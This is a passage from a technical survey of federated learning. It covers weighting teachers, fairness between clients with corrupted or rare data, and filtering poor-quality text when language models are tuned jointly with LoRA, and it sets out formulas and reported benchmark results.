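Kovalchuk and colleagues show why a plain average of many teachers is sometimes enough. They prove a limit on the average squared distance between the combined predictions and those of an ideal model:

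$$B^2+\sigma^2\left[\rho+(1-\rho)\sum_i w_i^2\right]$$

Here $B$ is an upper bound on the bias, the error that remains after random variation averages out. The variance of each teacher's errors is at most $\sigma^2$, the correlation between different teachers' errors is at most $\rho$, and $w_i$ is the weight of teacher $i$. With 20 equally weighted teachers, the squared weights sum to 0.05, so averaging reduces the variance term to 5% of $\sigma^2$ if the teachers' errors are uncorrelated, but only to about 53% if the correlation is 0.5. Averaging does not remove a bias that the teachers share.

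One method gives less weight to a teacher when its outputs on a public image differ from its outputs on its own data. With clean CIFAR-10 images and only two classes per client, the method raised accuracy from 21.70% to 39.51%. With nine classes per client, it reached 73.16%, below the 75.42% from plain averaging, because concentrating the weight on a few teachers lost some of the benefit of averaging. The method detects classes that are unfamiliar to a teacher, so a teacher that has learned from wrong labels might still produce typical outputs and keep its full weight.

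A teacher's confidence is not a reliable guide either, as the cat example suggests. *CRAD* (Bilbeisi, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested giving more weight to confident teachers. Compared with equal weights, this raised accuracy from 77.19% to 77.41% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 87.59% to 86.41% on images of stained tissue.

Their own method judges each teacher separately for each class. The clients send one another whole models instead of predictions, and each student runs the other models on its own images, so no public data are necessary. The messages are much larger, at 194 MB per client per round compared with 0.38 MB for FedMD. Each client also reports its accuracy on images that it has held back from training. From $n$ images of a class and a slightly adjusted accuracy $\tilde a$, the student calculates the teacher's weight, leaving out a tiny constant:

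$$w=\frac{n+4}{\tilde a\,(1-\tilde a)}$$

The weight increases with the number of images. But the formula is symmetric around 50% accuracy, so with 100 images, a teacher that is right 5% of the time gets the same weight as one that is right 95% of the time. Both get about four times the weight of a teacher that is right half the time. Bilbeisi and colleagues therefore first remove teachers that have few examples of the class or disagree most with the others, which works only if bad teachers are a minority. The full method reached 78.60% on CIFAR-10 and 89.44% on the tissue images. On CIFAR-100, where each client had few examples of each class, it reached 48.22%, compared with 41.53% for equal weights.

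These experiments used uneven data, not corrupted data. Corruption could make the self-reported accuracy misleading. A client with consistently wrong labels would test its model on the same wrong labels and might report high accuracy, and a client with blurred images would report its accuracy on blurred images.

*A Second Opinion for Every Label* (2026) checks each label with a model that was not trained on it. Each client splits its data into two halves. The clients jointly train one teacher on the first halves and another on the second halves, and each teacher checks the labels in the halves it was not trained on. A teacher trained at a single client would still learn that client's habitual mistakes. Training across clients reduces the effect of these mistakes, provided that different clients confuse different classes.

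*FedeKD* (Nguyen, Wang and Ku, 2026) adjusts how much the student learns from the teacher on each image, using a score computed from both models' predictions. The score is the average of the KL divergences in both directions divided by the two models' combined uncertainty, so it is highest when both are confident but disagree. In the cat example, the confident wrong teacher scores 0.80 and the uncertain one 0.11. The student gives less weight to images with higher scores. An image scoring one standard deviation above the batch average gets a weight of 0.27, and one scoring the same distance below gets 0.73.

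This would have protected the correct student from the confident wrong teacher. But the score would be the same if the two models swapped roles, so a student that had learned from bad data would give little weight to the images on which it most needed correction from a teacher that was right.

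## Who bears the loss: fairness between participants

The harm from bad data rarely falls evenly on the members of a federation, and an average over all clients hides the differences. In the greenhouse example, joining the federation helped clients with clean data if they had few records and hurt them if they had many. When clients exchanged predictions, the strongest networks lost the most.

### Three meanings of fairness

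Researchers use the word "fair" for three different goals.

The first kind of fairness is similar accuracy for every client. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, call one model fairer than another if its accuracy varies less between clients. They do not aim for identical accuracy, because some clients' data are harder than others'.

The second goal, equal treatment of demographic groups, concerns the people described in the data. In *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, Wu, Curtis and Robinson (2026) measure it with the statistical parity difference, the share of one group that receives a favourable prediction minus the corresponding share of the other. If a model predicts that 90% of one racial group and 60% of another will pass the bar exam, the difference is 0.30.

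The third goal is for each client to benefit in proportion to its contribution. FedAvg cannot meet this goal because it gives every client the same model, as *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (2020) points out. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) measures this kind of fairness as the correlation between the accuracy each client reaches alone and the accuracy of the model it finally receives. *Models of fairness in federated learning* (2021) instead measures contribution by the number of examples, so a client with 1,000 mislabelled records would count as a large contributor.

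Corrupted clients can make all three kinds of fairness worse:

| Goal | Example | Less bad data | More bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar accuracy | Squared error at a good and a bad greenhouse | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.02 and 1.75 |
| Equal treatment of groups | Gap in predicted bar exam passes | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Benefit in proportion to contribution | Correlation between accuracy alone and after exchanging predictions | 0.97 | 0.86 |

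The first row compares ten good thermometers with seven good and three noisy ones, using the average of fully trained models. The second, from Wu, Curtis and Robinson, compares one of five clients passing on biased data with three of five. The third compares clean with half-corrupted images for the four clients in Fang and colleagues' study, so it is only a rough indication.

The goals can also conflict. A clinic with a poor scanner should get extra help under the first but a weaker model under the third.

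### Helping the worst-off client

FedAvg fits the model to whatever mixture of data the clients happen to hold. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, object that the people who later use the model may be a different mixture, for example if owners of expensive phones supplied most of the training data. They train for the worst possible mixture instead:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\pi}\;\sum_k \pi_k F_k(w)$$

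The weights $\pi_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. If any mixture is allowed, the maximum puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so the training objective is to minimize the highest client loss.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues proposed a milder version called q-FFL, for "q-fair federated learning":

$$\min_w\;\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

Here $p_k$ is the client's ordinary weight. The gradient of each term is $p_kF_k^q\nabla F_k$, so a client's influence is multiplied by its loss raised to the power $q$. Setting $q$ to 0 gives the ordinary objective, and a very large $q$ gives the agnostic one.

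In tests without added corruption, q-FFL raised accuracy for the worst tenth of clients, as intended, from 43.0% to 69.9% on a task of recognizing vehicles from sensor data. Accuracy for the best tenth fell from 95.7% to 94.0%, and average accuracy barely changed.

Corrupted clients often have a high loss too. Suppose seven clean clients have a loss of 0.2 and three corrupted ones have a loss of 1.0, all with equal datasets. FedAvg gives the corrupted clients 30% of the weight. Their share rises to 3/(1.4 + 3), or 68%, with $q=1$ and to 91% with $q=2$.

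In the greenhouse example, the exact solutions are:

| Objective | Slope | Error at a clean greenhouse | Error at a noisy greenhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($q=0$) | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.64 |
| q-FFL ($q=1$) | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.60 |
| Agnostic | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The agnostic slope is exactly the slope a noisy greenhouse would have fitted alone. The greenhouses' errors are now more alike, mainly because the seven clean greenhouses do worse. The three owners of noisy greenhouses at least gain something from this if they keep their thermometers.

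When a client's labels are wrong, minimising the worst-case loss may help no one. Suppose there are ten classes and one client's labels are completely random. The lowest average loss a model can reach on new examples from this client is $\ln 10$, about 2.30, which it gets by giving every class a probability of 10%. If this client's pictures look like everyone else's, the model with the smallest worst-case loss gives every class 10% for all clients. One such client among a thousand would be enough to make the ideal agnostic model useless. In practice, a large network might memorise the random labels first. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that their approach reduces bias from the training procedure but not bias in the training data.

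*Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) tested TERM, a later method of the same kind. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, 20% of the clients were given random labels, and accuracy was measured on the other clients. FedAvg's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 89.7%, while TERM's fell from 90.9% to 75.1%.

### Giving high-loss clients less weight

The opposite approach is to trust clients with a low loss. Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning, or ARFL, is the method that Li, Ngai and colleagues designed for corrupted clients. It chooses the model $w$ and the clients' weights $\alpha_i$ together:

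$$\min_{w,\alpha}\;\sum_i \alpha_i F_i(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\frac{\alpha_i^2}{n_i}$$

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The first term alone would give all the weight to the client with the lowest loss. The second term prevents this, because it is smallest when each client's weight is proportional to its number of examples $n_i$, as in FedAvg. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

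For a fixed model, the best weights are

$$\alpha_i=\frac{n_i}{M_p}\left[1+\frac{M_p(\bar F_p-F_i)}{\lambda}\right]_+$$

where $p$ is the number of clients that keep any weight, $M_p$ is their total number of examples and $\bar F_p$ is their average loss. The plus sign means that negative values become zero. A client therefore gets no weight at all once its loss exceeds the average by $\lambda/M_p$ or more.

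The next table applies this formula to the ten clients from before, with $M$ as the total number of examples in the federation.

| Method | Weight of seven clients with loss 0.2 | Weight of three clients with loss 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | 32% | 68% |
| FedAvg | 70% | 30% |
| ARFL, $\lambda=M$ | 87% | 13% |
| ARFL, $\lambda=M/2$ | 100% | 0% |

Li, Ngai and colleagues tested ARFL after corrupting the data of half the clients, either by shuffling all the labels or by adding random noise to every pixel.

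| Test accuracy | FedAvg, all clean | FedAvg | Geometric median | ARFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shuffled labels | 73.59% | 47.00% | 40.26% | 69.66% |
| Handwriting, shuffled labels | 82.12% | 39.69% | 52.02% | 81.35% |
| Shakespeare, shuffled labels | 53.80% | 47.70% | 32.49% | 51.61% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy pixels | 73.59% | 73.61% | 73.69% | 73.29% |

With shuffled labels, ARFL recovered most of the lost accuracy on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy did not change significantly until more than 60% of clients were corrupted. Noisy pixels had not lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, so ARFL had no loss to recover there.

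The method works less well when many clients share the same fault, because the model can then fit the fault, which lowers those clients' losses. Li, Ngai and colleagues describe this as collusion, but a shared software bug could have the same effect.

The researchers also set $\lambda$ to $M$ for runs with corruption and to 10,000 times $M$ for runs without it. At the larger value, ARFL is almost identical to FedAvg, so its good result on clean data (73.42% on CIFAR-10) does not show how it affects clean clients when its protection is active. A real federation would have to choose $\lambda$ without knowing whether its data are corrupted.

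The protection can be unfair to clients with clean data. If the three clients with a loss of 1.0 had correct labels and rare data, ARFL would give them the same low weight. Li, Ngai and colleagues acknowledge this and regard robustness and fairness as competing aims.

### Telling rare data from wrong labels

In *FedPCA*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trace the conflict to using loss as the only signal, because a high loss can come from rare data as well as from wrong labels. In their tests on brain scans, a fair method did worse than FedAvg when some clients had wrong labels. Combining the fair method with a robust one reduced the weight of mislabelled clients, but also reduced the weight of clients with rare data.

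They compare the problem to a student who marks an exam against the teacher's answers. A low score alone is no reason to doubt the teacher, but a low score on problems that the student normally solves easily is. To estimate how well the model can handle a client's images, they add a second measurement that does not use the labels:

$$S=\log\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{C} n_j\lVert\bar\mu-\mu_j\rVert^2}{C-1}$$

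The images form $C$ clusters based on the model's features. Cluster $j$ has $n_j$ images and centre $\mu_j$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of all the features. The dispersion score $S$ is high when the clusters are far apart, which usually means the model can distinguish the classes.

| | Low dispersion | High dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss | Unusual | Common data |
| High loss | Probably rare data | Probably wrong labels |

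In each round, every client sends its loss and dispersion to the server, which sorts the clients into three groups. Clients with suspect labels either drop out or train only on images that the global model classifies confidently, using the model's predictions as labels. The server then gives extra weight to clients with low dispersion and reliable labels.

This still leaves some clients in the wrong group. A client with rare data and wrong labels would have high loss and low dispersion, so the server could treat it as merely rare and give it more weight. The server also always looks for three groups, so it may classify some clients as "mislabelled" even when no client has wrong labels.

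Some systems give the server even less information. In the setting of *FUSE* (2026), each client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power $q$ before sending it, so the server cannot tell whether a large result comes from a high loss or a large update.

### A personal model for each client

All these methods have to decide how much weight each client deserves in one shared model. Li, Hu and colleagues propose that each client also keep a model of its own. In their method, Ditto, the federation trains a global model $w^*$ as usual, and client $k$ trains a personal model $v_k$ to minimize

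$$F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k-w^*\rVert^2$$

The second term penalizes distance from the global model, much like the penalty that Schnoor and Tiomoko studied. Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each local step moves $v_k$ along the client's own gradient and pulls it towards the latest global model. The personal model never leaves the client, so Ditto needs no extra communication.

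In the greenhouse example, with a global slope of 0.85 and $\lambda=1$, a clean client's personal slope is (1 + 0.85)/2 = 0.925 and a noisy client's is (1 + 0.85)/3 = 0.62. Each is closer than the global slope to the client's own best slope, which is 1 for a clean client and 0.5 for a noisy one.

For a simple case in which each client estimates a single number, Li, Hu and colleagues derive the best value of $\lambda$:

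$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{nV},\qquad V=\tau^2+\frac{K_a\,(\tau_a^2-\tau^2)}{K(K-1)}$$

Each of the $K$ clients has $n$ examples with variance $\sigma^2$. The true values have variance $\tau^2$ at clean clients and a larger variance, $\tau_a^2$, at the $K_a$ corrupted clients.

Suppose ten clients have 100 examples each, with $\sigma^2=1$ and $\tau^2=0.01$. If all are clean, $\lambda^*$ is 1, so a personal estimate is half local and half global. If three are corrupted with $\tau_a^2=1$, $\lambda^*$ falls to 0.23 and the local share rises to 81%. To use the formula, a client would need to know how many of the others are corrupted and how badly.

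The next table gives average accuracy on the test data of clean clients only. The corrupted clients had random labels.

| Dataset | Corrupted clients | FedAvg | TERM | Alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 91.1% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| | 20% | 89.7% | 75.1% | 87.4% | 94.4% |
| | 50% | 85.5% | 63.7% | 87.6% | 93.7% |
| | 80% | 75.3% | 54.7% | 87.9% | 90.7% |
| Handwriting | None | 80.4% | 80.9% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
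| | 20% | 77.3% | 63.6% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| | 50% | 72.7% | 56.2% | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| | 80% | 57.4% | 47.8% | 60.7% | 67.2% |

The column for training alone shows when clean clients lose by joining FedAvg. On Fashion-MNIST, they would have done better alone once half of the clients were corrupted, but on handwriting, joining still gained them 10 points at that level of corruption.

Ditto was best in every row, partly because personal models help even when no client has bad data. On Fashion-MNIST it also resisted corruption much better, losing 0.6 points when half of the clients were corrupted, against 5.6 for FedAvg. On handwriting it lost 7.2 points and FedAvg 7.7, so it already had most of its lead there with clean data. Perhaps clients that cannot train a good model alone have to stay close to the global model and so take on more of its faults.

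Ditto's clients chose $\lambda$ using held-back local data, but Li, Hu and colleagues also assumed that each client could tell whether the corruption was strong, and so whether to pick from a lower or a higher set of values. Clients with fewer than four held-back examples used a fixed value of 0.1 or 1. Ditto also requires extra training on each device, which must store its personal model between rounds. Li, Hu and colleagues prove its benefits for fairness and robustness only for a class of linear problems.

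The results leave out the corrupted clients. A client with a permanently noisy camera would probably benefit from a personal model adapted to its images. A client with wrong labels would get a personal model that fits those labels more closely than the global model does, so Ditto may be worse than FedAvg for this client.

### When most clients pass on a bias

A model can treat a group unfairly even when its overall accuracy is high. Wu, Curtis and Robinson studied this in a system where clients communicate with the server only once, so the server cannot correct the model over many rounds. Each client is supposed to remove bias against a demographic group from a substitute dataset, then send that dataset in place of its real records. Unreliable clients fail to remove the bias.

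In one method, the server holds a small set of trusted records. It tries different sets of client weights, trains a model with each set, and checks the model's accuracy and fairness on the trusted records. It then adjusts the weights to improve both.

The test used records of 20,798 law students, split evenly among five clients, with race as the protected attribute. FedASL and FedNolowe, the two existing methods in the comparison, weight each client based on its loss. The table gives the parity gap on reliable clients' data; a gap of zero is best.

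| Method | One of five unreliable | Two of five | Three of five | Accuracy with three of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | 0.1465 | 0.2254 | 0.3133 | 88.64% |
| FedNolowe | 0.0867 | 0.1534 | 0.2574 | 88.23% |
| FedASL | 0.0397 | 0.0567 | 0.4948 | 87.94% |
| New method | 0.0369 | 0.0382 | 0.0403 | 84.72% |

FedASL did well until most clients were unreliable, and then did worse than plain pooling. It gives more weight to clients whose loss is near the median, and when three of five clients are unreliable, the median client is one of them. In an idealized version of the test, FedASL gave the three unreliable clients 93% of the weight, FedNolowe 55%, and the new method none. When the task was to predict from Dutch records who had a prestigious job, the gap between the sexes with three unreliable clients was 0.0442 for the new method, 0.1378 for FedNolowe and 0.2092 for FedASL.

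Making predictions fairer with the new method lowered accuracy by 4 points on the law student data. Accuracy here is the share of predictions that match the recorded exam results, so if recorded pass rates differ between groups and a model predicts equal rates, some of its predictions must differ from the records.

The unreliable clients in this study sent their original data. They had no faulty sensors and no labels known to be wrong, which may be why the accuracy of plain pooling rose slightly, from 88.21% to 88.64%, as their number increased. The experiment shows that loss is a poor indicator of demographic bias, but it provides little evidence about noise or compression.

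Wu, Curtis and Robinson acknowledge that the trusted records are another difficulty. They make up only 0.5% of each client's training data, or the records of about 17 law students, but a federation that exists to keep records private may be unable to share any.

### What exclusion costs

A weight of zero has the same effect as excluding a client. Talukder, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Clients*, defend this for clients with poor data, arguing that these clients could not do well on their own anyway and that including them risks making the model worse for everyone. In their system, FedSRC, the clients exclude themselves:

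1. The server takes the training losses from the previous round and sets a threshold at the median plus a multiple of their spread.
2. Each client downloads the global model and measures its loss on local data.
3. If the loss is above the client's threshold, the client skips the round. Otherwise it trains and sends its update.

Clients report their losses anonymously, so the server keeps no record of which ones have bad data. Letting clients sit out also reduces computation across the federation by up to 55% and communication by up to 30%. With 30% of clients corrupted by wrong labels or noise, accuracy on the handwriting data rose from 74.9% with FedAvg to 78.0%. On CIFAR-10 with uneven classes, it rose from 55.2% to 56.8%.

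An excluded client in FedSRC still receives the global model but loses its influence over it. A client with wrong labels may benefit from exclusion, since it gets a better model than its own data could produce and saves battery power. If a client's camera is faulty and stays in use, the model will be less suited to its pictures. An excluded client loses more in systems that reward contribution, such as the one in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, because a client with a poor reputation also receives a weaker model.

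Excluding a client is hardest to justify when its data is good. Talukder and colleagues define a bad client as one whose inclusion raises the final global loss by more than a set amount. A clean client with unusual data can meet this definition if it draws the model away from the majority, and they accept that the definition is only approximate. In their best setting on the handwriting data, FedSRC excluded about 37% of clients when 30% were corrupted. Even if it caught every corrupted client, it also excluded at least one in ten clean clients, or 7% of all clients.

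Clients with few classes may be particularly at risk. FedSRC adjusts each client's threshold by an index $H$ that is higher when a client has few classes or an uneven mixture of them:

$$\text{client's threshold}=\text{server's threshold}\times(1-\beta H)$$

The formula makes it harder for such clients to take part, although Talukder and colleagues write that it makes it easier. With a server threshold of 2.0 and $\beta=0.5$, a client with $H=0.8$ must have a loss below 1.2, while a client with an even mixture of all classes only needs a loss below 2.0. The stricter limit has some justification, because Talukder and colleagues found that corrupted clients with few classes can have lower losses than clean clients with many. But it also applies to clean clients with few classes.

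Early in training, clients with very rare data and clients with bad data had similar losses. The bad clients' losses became clearly higher only later. To avoid shutting out rare data permanently, FedSRC can let excluded clients back in occasionally, for example 10% of the time. This also readmits corrupted clients, and accuracy fell when the chance of readmission was high. Talukder and colleagues report accuracy for the federation as a whole but not for the clients that sat out, so it remains unknown how much sitting out hurt them.

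When clients serve different populations, excluding a client can remove a whole demographic group from the training data. *Fairis* (2026) identifies this problem in FairFed, a method meant to protect such groups. FairFed lowers the weight of clients whose fairness score is far from the average, so a biased client can lose all its weight, leaving the group it serves with no influence on the shared model. *CoRe-Fed* (2026) similarly gives more weight to clients whose features agree with the global model's, but partly offsets this by raising the weight of clients that have taken part less often.

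Tsai and colleagues found that excluding clients can raise or lower accuracy depending on the fault, and they propose a compromise based on turns. Each client has a fairness score that rises every round and drops back when the server selects it. The server shortlists the clients with the highest fairness scores, which are those that have waited longest. If the clients' quality scores differ greatly, the server makes the shortlist longer, which gives high-quality clients a better chance of selection even if they haven't waited long. Tsai and colleagues chose this rule because they consider mislabelled data the greater danger, but they accept that it can be wrong when clients with low quality scores merely have few classes.

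The quality score may also exaggerate small differences. It rescales the test accuracies of the clients' models so that the worst client always scores 0 and the best scores 1. If half the models reached 90% and half 91%, the scores would vary as much as if half had reached 10% and half 90%. The server would then lengthen the shortlist just as much, and clients that are only one percentage point behind could wait longer for their turn.

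## Poor-quality text in the joint tuning of language models

Most of the models discussed so far started from random parameters. An organisation that wants a language model usually starts with one already trained on a huge amount of text, then trains it a little further on questions with good answers, which is called instruction tuning. Hospitals or banks can tune a model jointly through federated learning when none of them has enough examples of its own.

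### Sharing a small part of a large model

A language model has billions of parameters, too many for most clients to train and send in every round. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to some of them. If $W_0$ is a frozen weight matrix, the tuned matrix is

$$W=W_0+BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the two together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. The number 16 is the rank, and the pair of matrices is an adapter.

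In the simplest federated version, each client trains $A$ and $B$ on its own text and sends them to the server, which averages the $A$s and $B$s separately and returns the results. In *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (Franklin, 2026), the tuned model had 1.1 billion parameters, while each client's adapters had 2.25 million and took up 9 MB.

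### What poor text looks like

*Enhancing Data Quality in Federated Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes three common faults: answers cut off by a word limit, answers with important terms missing, and answers that belong to another question. In one example, a question about a drug for pulmonary hypertension is paired with a fluent, correct answer to a different question, about bone marrow cancer.

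Duplicated text may contain no errors, but the training loss counts every copy. Abadi, Dasu and Sarkar (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)*, removed duplicates that made up 10% to 30% of the data in their federations. This improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 19.62%. On its own, a client can find duplicates within its files but, as *FedRW* (2025) points out, not those it shares with other clients. Abadi and colleagues find shared duplicates with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets parties identify the items they have in common without revealing the rest.

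### How the server mixes two clients' adapters

What a client has learned is the product $B_iA_i$, so the server ought to average the products. If it averages the factors separately, it gets something else, which *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) writes out in full. For $m$ equal clients,

$$\left(\frac1m\sum_i B_i\right)\left(\frac1m\sum_j A_j\right)=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}B_iA_j$$

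The sum contains every client's $B$ multiplied by every client's $A$. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls the mixed products "chimeric" because each combines factors trained on two different clients' data and matches nothing that any client learned.

With ten clients, three of them corrupted, there are 100 products:

| Product | Number |
|---|---|
| Clean $B$, clean $A$ | 7 × 7 = 49 |
| Clean $B$, corrupted $A$ | 7 × 3 = 21 |
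| Corrupted $B$, clean $A$ | 3 × 7 = 21 |
| Both corrupted | 3 × 3 = 9 |

So 51 of the 100 products $B_iA_j$ contain at least one corrupted factor, compared with 3 of 10 if the server averages each client's own product $B_iA_i$. When clients are weighted unequally, $B_iA_j$ has weight $p_ip_j$, where $p_i$ is client $i$'s averaging weight. At a corruption level of $\epsilon$, the affected share is therefore $1-(1-\epsilon)^2$.

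### Why 51% does not measure the harm

The count says nothing about how far each product moves the model. All clients start a round from the same $B$ and $A$ and change them by $\Delta B_i$ and $\Delta A_i$. *CFLoRA* (2026) expands the separately averaged result in these terms:

$$BA+\overline{\Delta B}\,A+B\,\overline{\Delta A}+\overline{\Delta B}\;\overline{\Delta A}$$

The bars stand for weighted averages over clients. Only the last of the four terms differs from its counterpart in the correct average. It is a product of two changes, so it is small if the changes are small.

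For example, an adapter might have two factors, each a single number that starts at 1. Seven clean clients raise both numbers by some amount, and three corrupted clients lower both by the same amount.

| Change in each factor | Clean clients only | Products averaged | Factors averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.65 | 1.44 |

When the changes are small, the corrupted clients lower the result by 0.120 if the server averages products and by 0.128 if it averages factors, so the mixing adds about 7% to the damage. When the changes are large, the mixing adds 35%. The count is 51% in both cases. Longer local training between averages probably increases the effect of the mixing.

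Mixing clients' factors can also do harm when every client's data is clean. If one client has $B=A=1$ and another has $B=A=-1$, both have the product $BA=1$, but the averaged factors are both zero, so the combined adapter is also zero. Such an extreme case is unlikely when clients share a starting point.

Several methods remove the mixed products:

- *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024) freezes $A$ at its random starting value, so clients train and share only $B$.
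- FLoRA places the clients' $B$s side by side and stacks their $A$s, so that multiplying the two gives the sum of the clients' own products.
- *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) averages the factors but adds the resulting error back into the frozen weights.

With clean, evenly spread data, Franklin found that separate averaging matched FLoRA in both communication and loss on new examples. Freezing $A$ did slightly worse than either, with a loss about 0.025 higher than FLoRA's. The experiment included no corrupted clients, so it shows only that mixed products can be harmless. None of these methods removes the corrupted clients' own products, which keep their full 30% of the weight.

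### One mismatched client in ten

In *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, He, Chen and Feng (2026) show how much damage is still possible without any mixed products. They pretrained a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to continue a string of letters that had appeared earlier in a sequence. Ten clients then tuned it with LoRA on 2,000 sequences each. Nine had compatible copying tasks and the tenth had a mismatched one. For the FedAvg comparison, the server averaged the complete tuned matrices instead of $A$ and $B$.

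| Accuracy for the nine clean clients | Same task | Varied tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 78.27% | 77.77% |
| FedAvg, nine clean clients | 79.17% | 76.96% |
| FedAvg, all ten | 62.94% | 75.96% |
| CLAIR | 78.48% | 77.90% |

When the nine clients had the same task, joining a clean federation gained them 0.9 points, but adding one bad client turned this gain into a 15-point loss. Corrupted data with a tenth of the weight did far less damage in most of the image experiments. The clients seem to have averaged their models only once, after tuning, so the clean clients had no later rounds to repair the damage. When the tasks varied, the bad client lowered the result by only 1 point, but averaging was worse than training alone even without it.

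CLAIR, the method that He and colleagues propose, subtracts the clients' tuned matrices from one another in pairs, which cancels the pretrained weights. The differences between clean clients should follow a few shared patterns. Pairs that include a bad client leave a remainder that does not fit these patterns, and CLAIR drops any client with such a remainder in too many of its pairs. It then averages out the clean clients' remaining errors but keeps each client's own variation within the shared patterns.

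CLAIR identified the bad client exactly in both settings, although the proof does not cover this case. At the rank used here, 3, the proof requires that fewer than one pair of clients in 48 include a bad client, but with one bad client in ten, one pair in five does. CLAIR improved on training alone by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, so its main benefit was avoiding harm.

The bad client in this study had a different task, not faulty text. Its data might have been perfectly good for its own purposes.

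### Scoring answers without showing them

Other researchers remove bad examples before they affect the adapter. Du, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FedDQC*, let each client score its own text with the shared model. The score, called instruction-response alignment or IRA, measures how much the question helps the model to predict the answer:

$$\mathrm{IRA}(q,a)=L(a)-L(a\mid q)$$

Here $L(a)$ is the model's loss on the answer alone, and $L(a\mid q)$ is its loss on the answer given the question. If an answer has a loss of 60 alone and 40 after its own question, its score is 60 − 40 = 20. After a different question, the loss might be 61, giving a score of −1.

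Clients discard examples that score below a common threshold. They train first on the highest-scoring third of the examples they keep, then rescore the others with the improved model and train on the next third. Scoring takes about 1% of the training time and doesn't require clients to send text to the server.

As printed, the score's formula adds up the loss over all the words of the answer, so a long answer that the question makes slightly easier to predict can outscore a short one that it makes much easier to predict. Du and colleagues also show a correct medical answer that scored in the lowest 1% because its question was long and complicated. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) warns that another measure can undervalue short answers that are correct and useful, and advises against using any single measure as a universal filter.

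### Half of the answers swapped

Du and colleagues tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on 8,000 examples spread across five clients. They then swapped answers between questions in half of the examples.

| | PubMedQA (medicine) | AQUA-RAT (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All answers correct | 75.0% | 29.9% |
| Half swapped, no filter | 68.1% | 20.5% |
| IRA filter, random order | 72.5% | 25.2% |
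| IRA filter, highest scores first | 75.1% | 29.0% |

The top row has twice as many good answers as the second, so part of the 7-point fall on PubMedQA comes from losing good data. Du and colleagues also trained on parts of the clean data separately, and got 73.0% with the higher-scoring part and 72.3% with the lower-scoring part. If each part was about half, losing half of the good answers lowered the score by 2 to 3 points, and the swapped answers lowered it by another 4 or 5.

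In the table, filtering alone brought accuracy on PubMedQA back to 72.5%, and training on high-scoring examples first produced the rest of the recovery. Part of FedDQC's advantage therefore comes from a better training order, which might help with clean data too. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, GPT-4 as judge preferred the unfiltered model's answers to the clean-trained model's 26.6% of the time. With FedDQC, this rose to 72.1%.

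Other faults did less damage on PubMedQA. The paper's clean figure for these runs is 75.7%.

| Fault in half of the examples | No filter | Perplexity filter | FedDQC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped answers | 68.1% | 70.3% | 75.1% |
| Deleted words | 69.1% | 72.2% | 71.0% |
| Substituted words | 72.0% | 68.9% | 73.9% |
| Truncated answers | 73.0% | 69.4% | 74.1% |
| Noisy words | 73.4% | 72.7% | 73.7% |
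| Mixture | 70.0% | 64.4% | 73.1% |

A perplexity filter removes text to which the model assigns low probability. It did more harm than good in four of the six rows, perhaps because correct medical text is full of rare terms, while a truncated answer reads normally until it stops.

After filtering with IRA, 93% of the remaining examples were good, compared with 88% for perplexity and 50% for DataInf, which estimates each example's effect on a trusted test set. DataInf's selection was no better than chance, yet it gave 72.8% accuracy with swapped answers, compared with 70.3% for perplexity. Either accuracy depends on more than the share of good examples, or the results vary more between runs than the tables suggest.

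### Twenty clients with medical text

Zhao, Du and colleagues used the same model with 20 clients and truncated, incomplete and swapped answers. They say that 40% of the examples were faulty, but also that 3,200 of 16,000 were, which is 20%. Their clean comparison leaves out the faulty examples without replacing them, so the difference between the first two rows is the harm done by including bad text. The figures are average accuracy on four sets of medical exam questions.

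| | Pooled data | Federated, faults spread evenly | Federated, faults spread unevenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty examples included | 39.8% | 34.8% | 39.6% |
| Good examples only | 44.2% | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 39.9% | 36.2% | 37.4% |
| ConPro filter | 44.5% | 44.3% | 44.4% |

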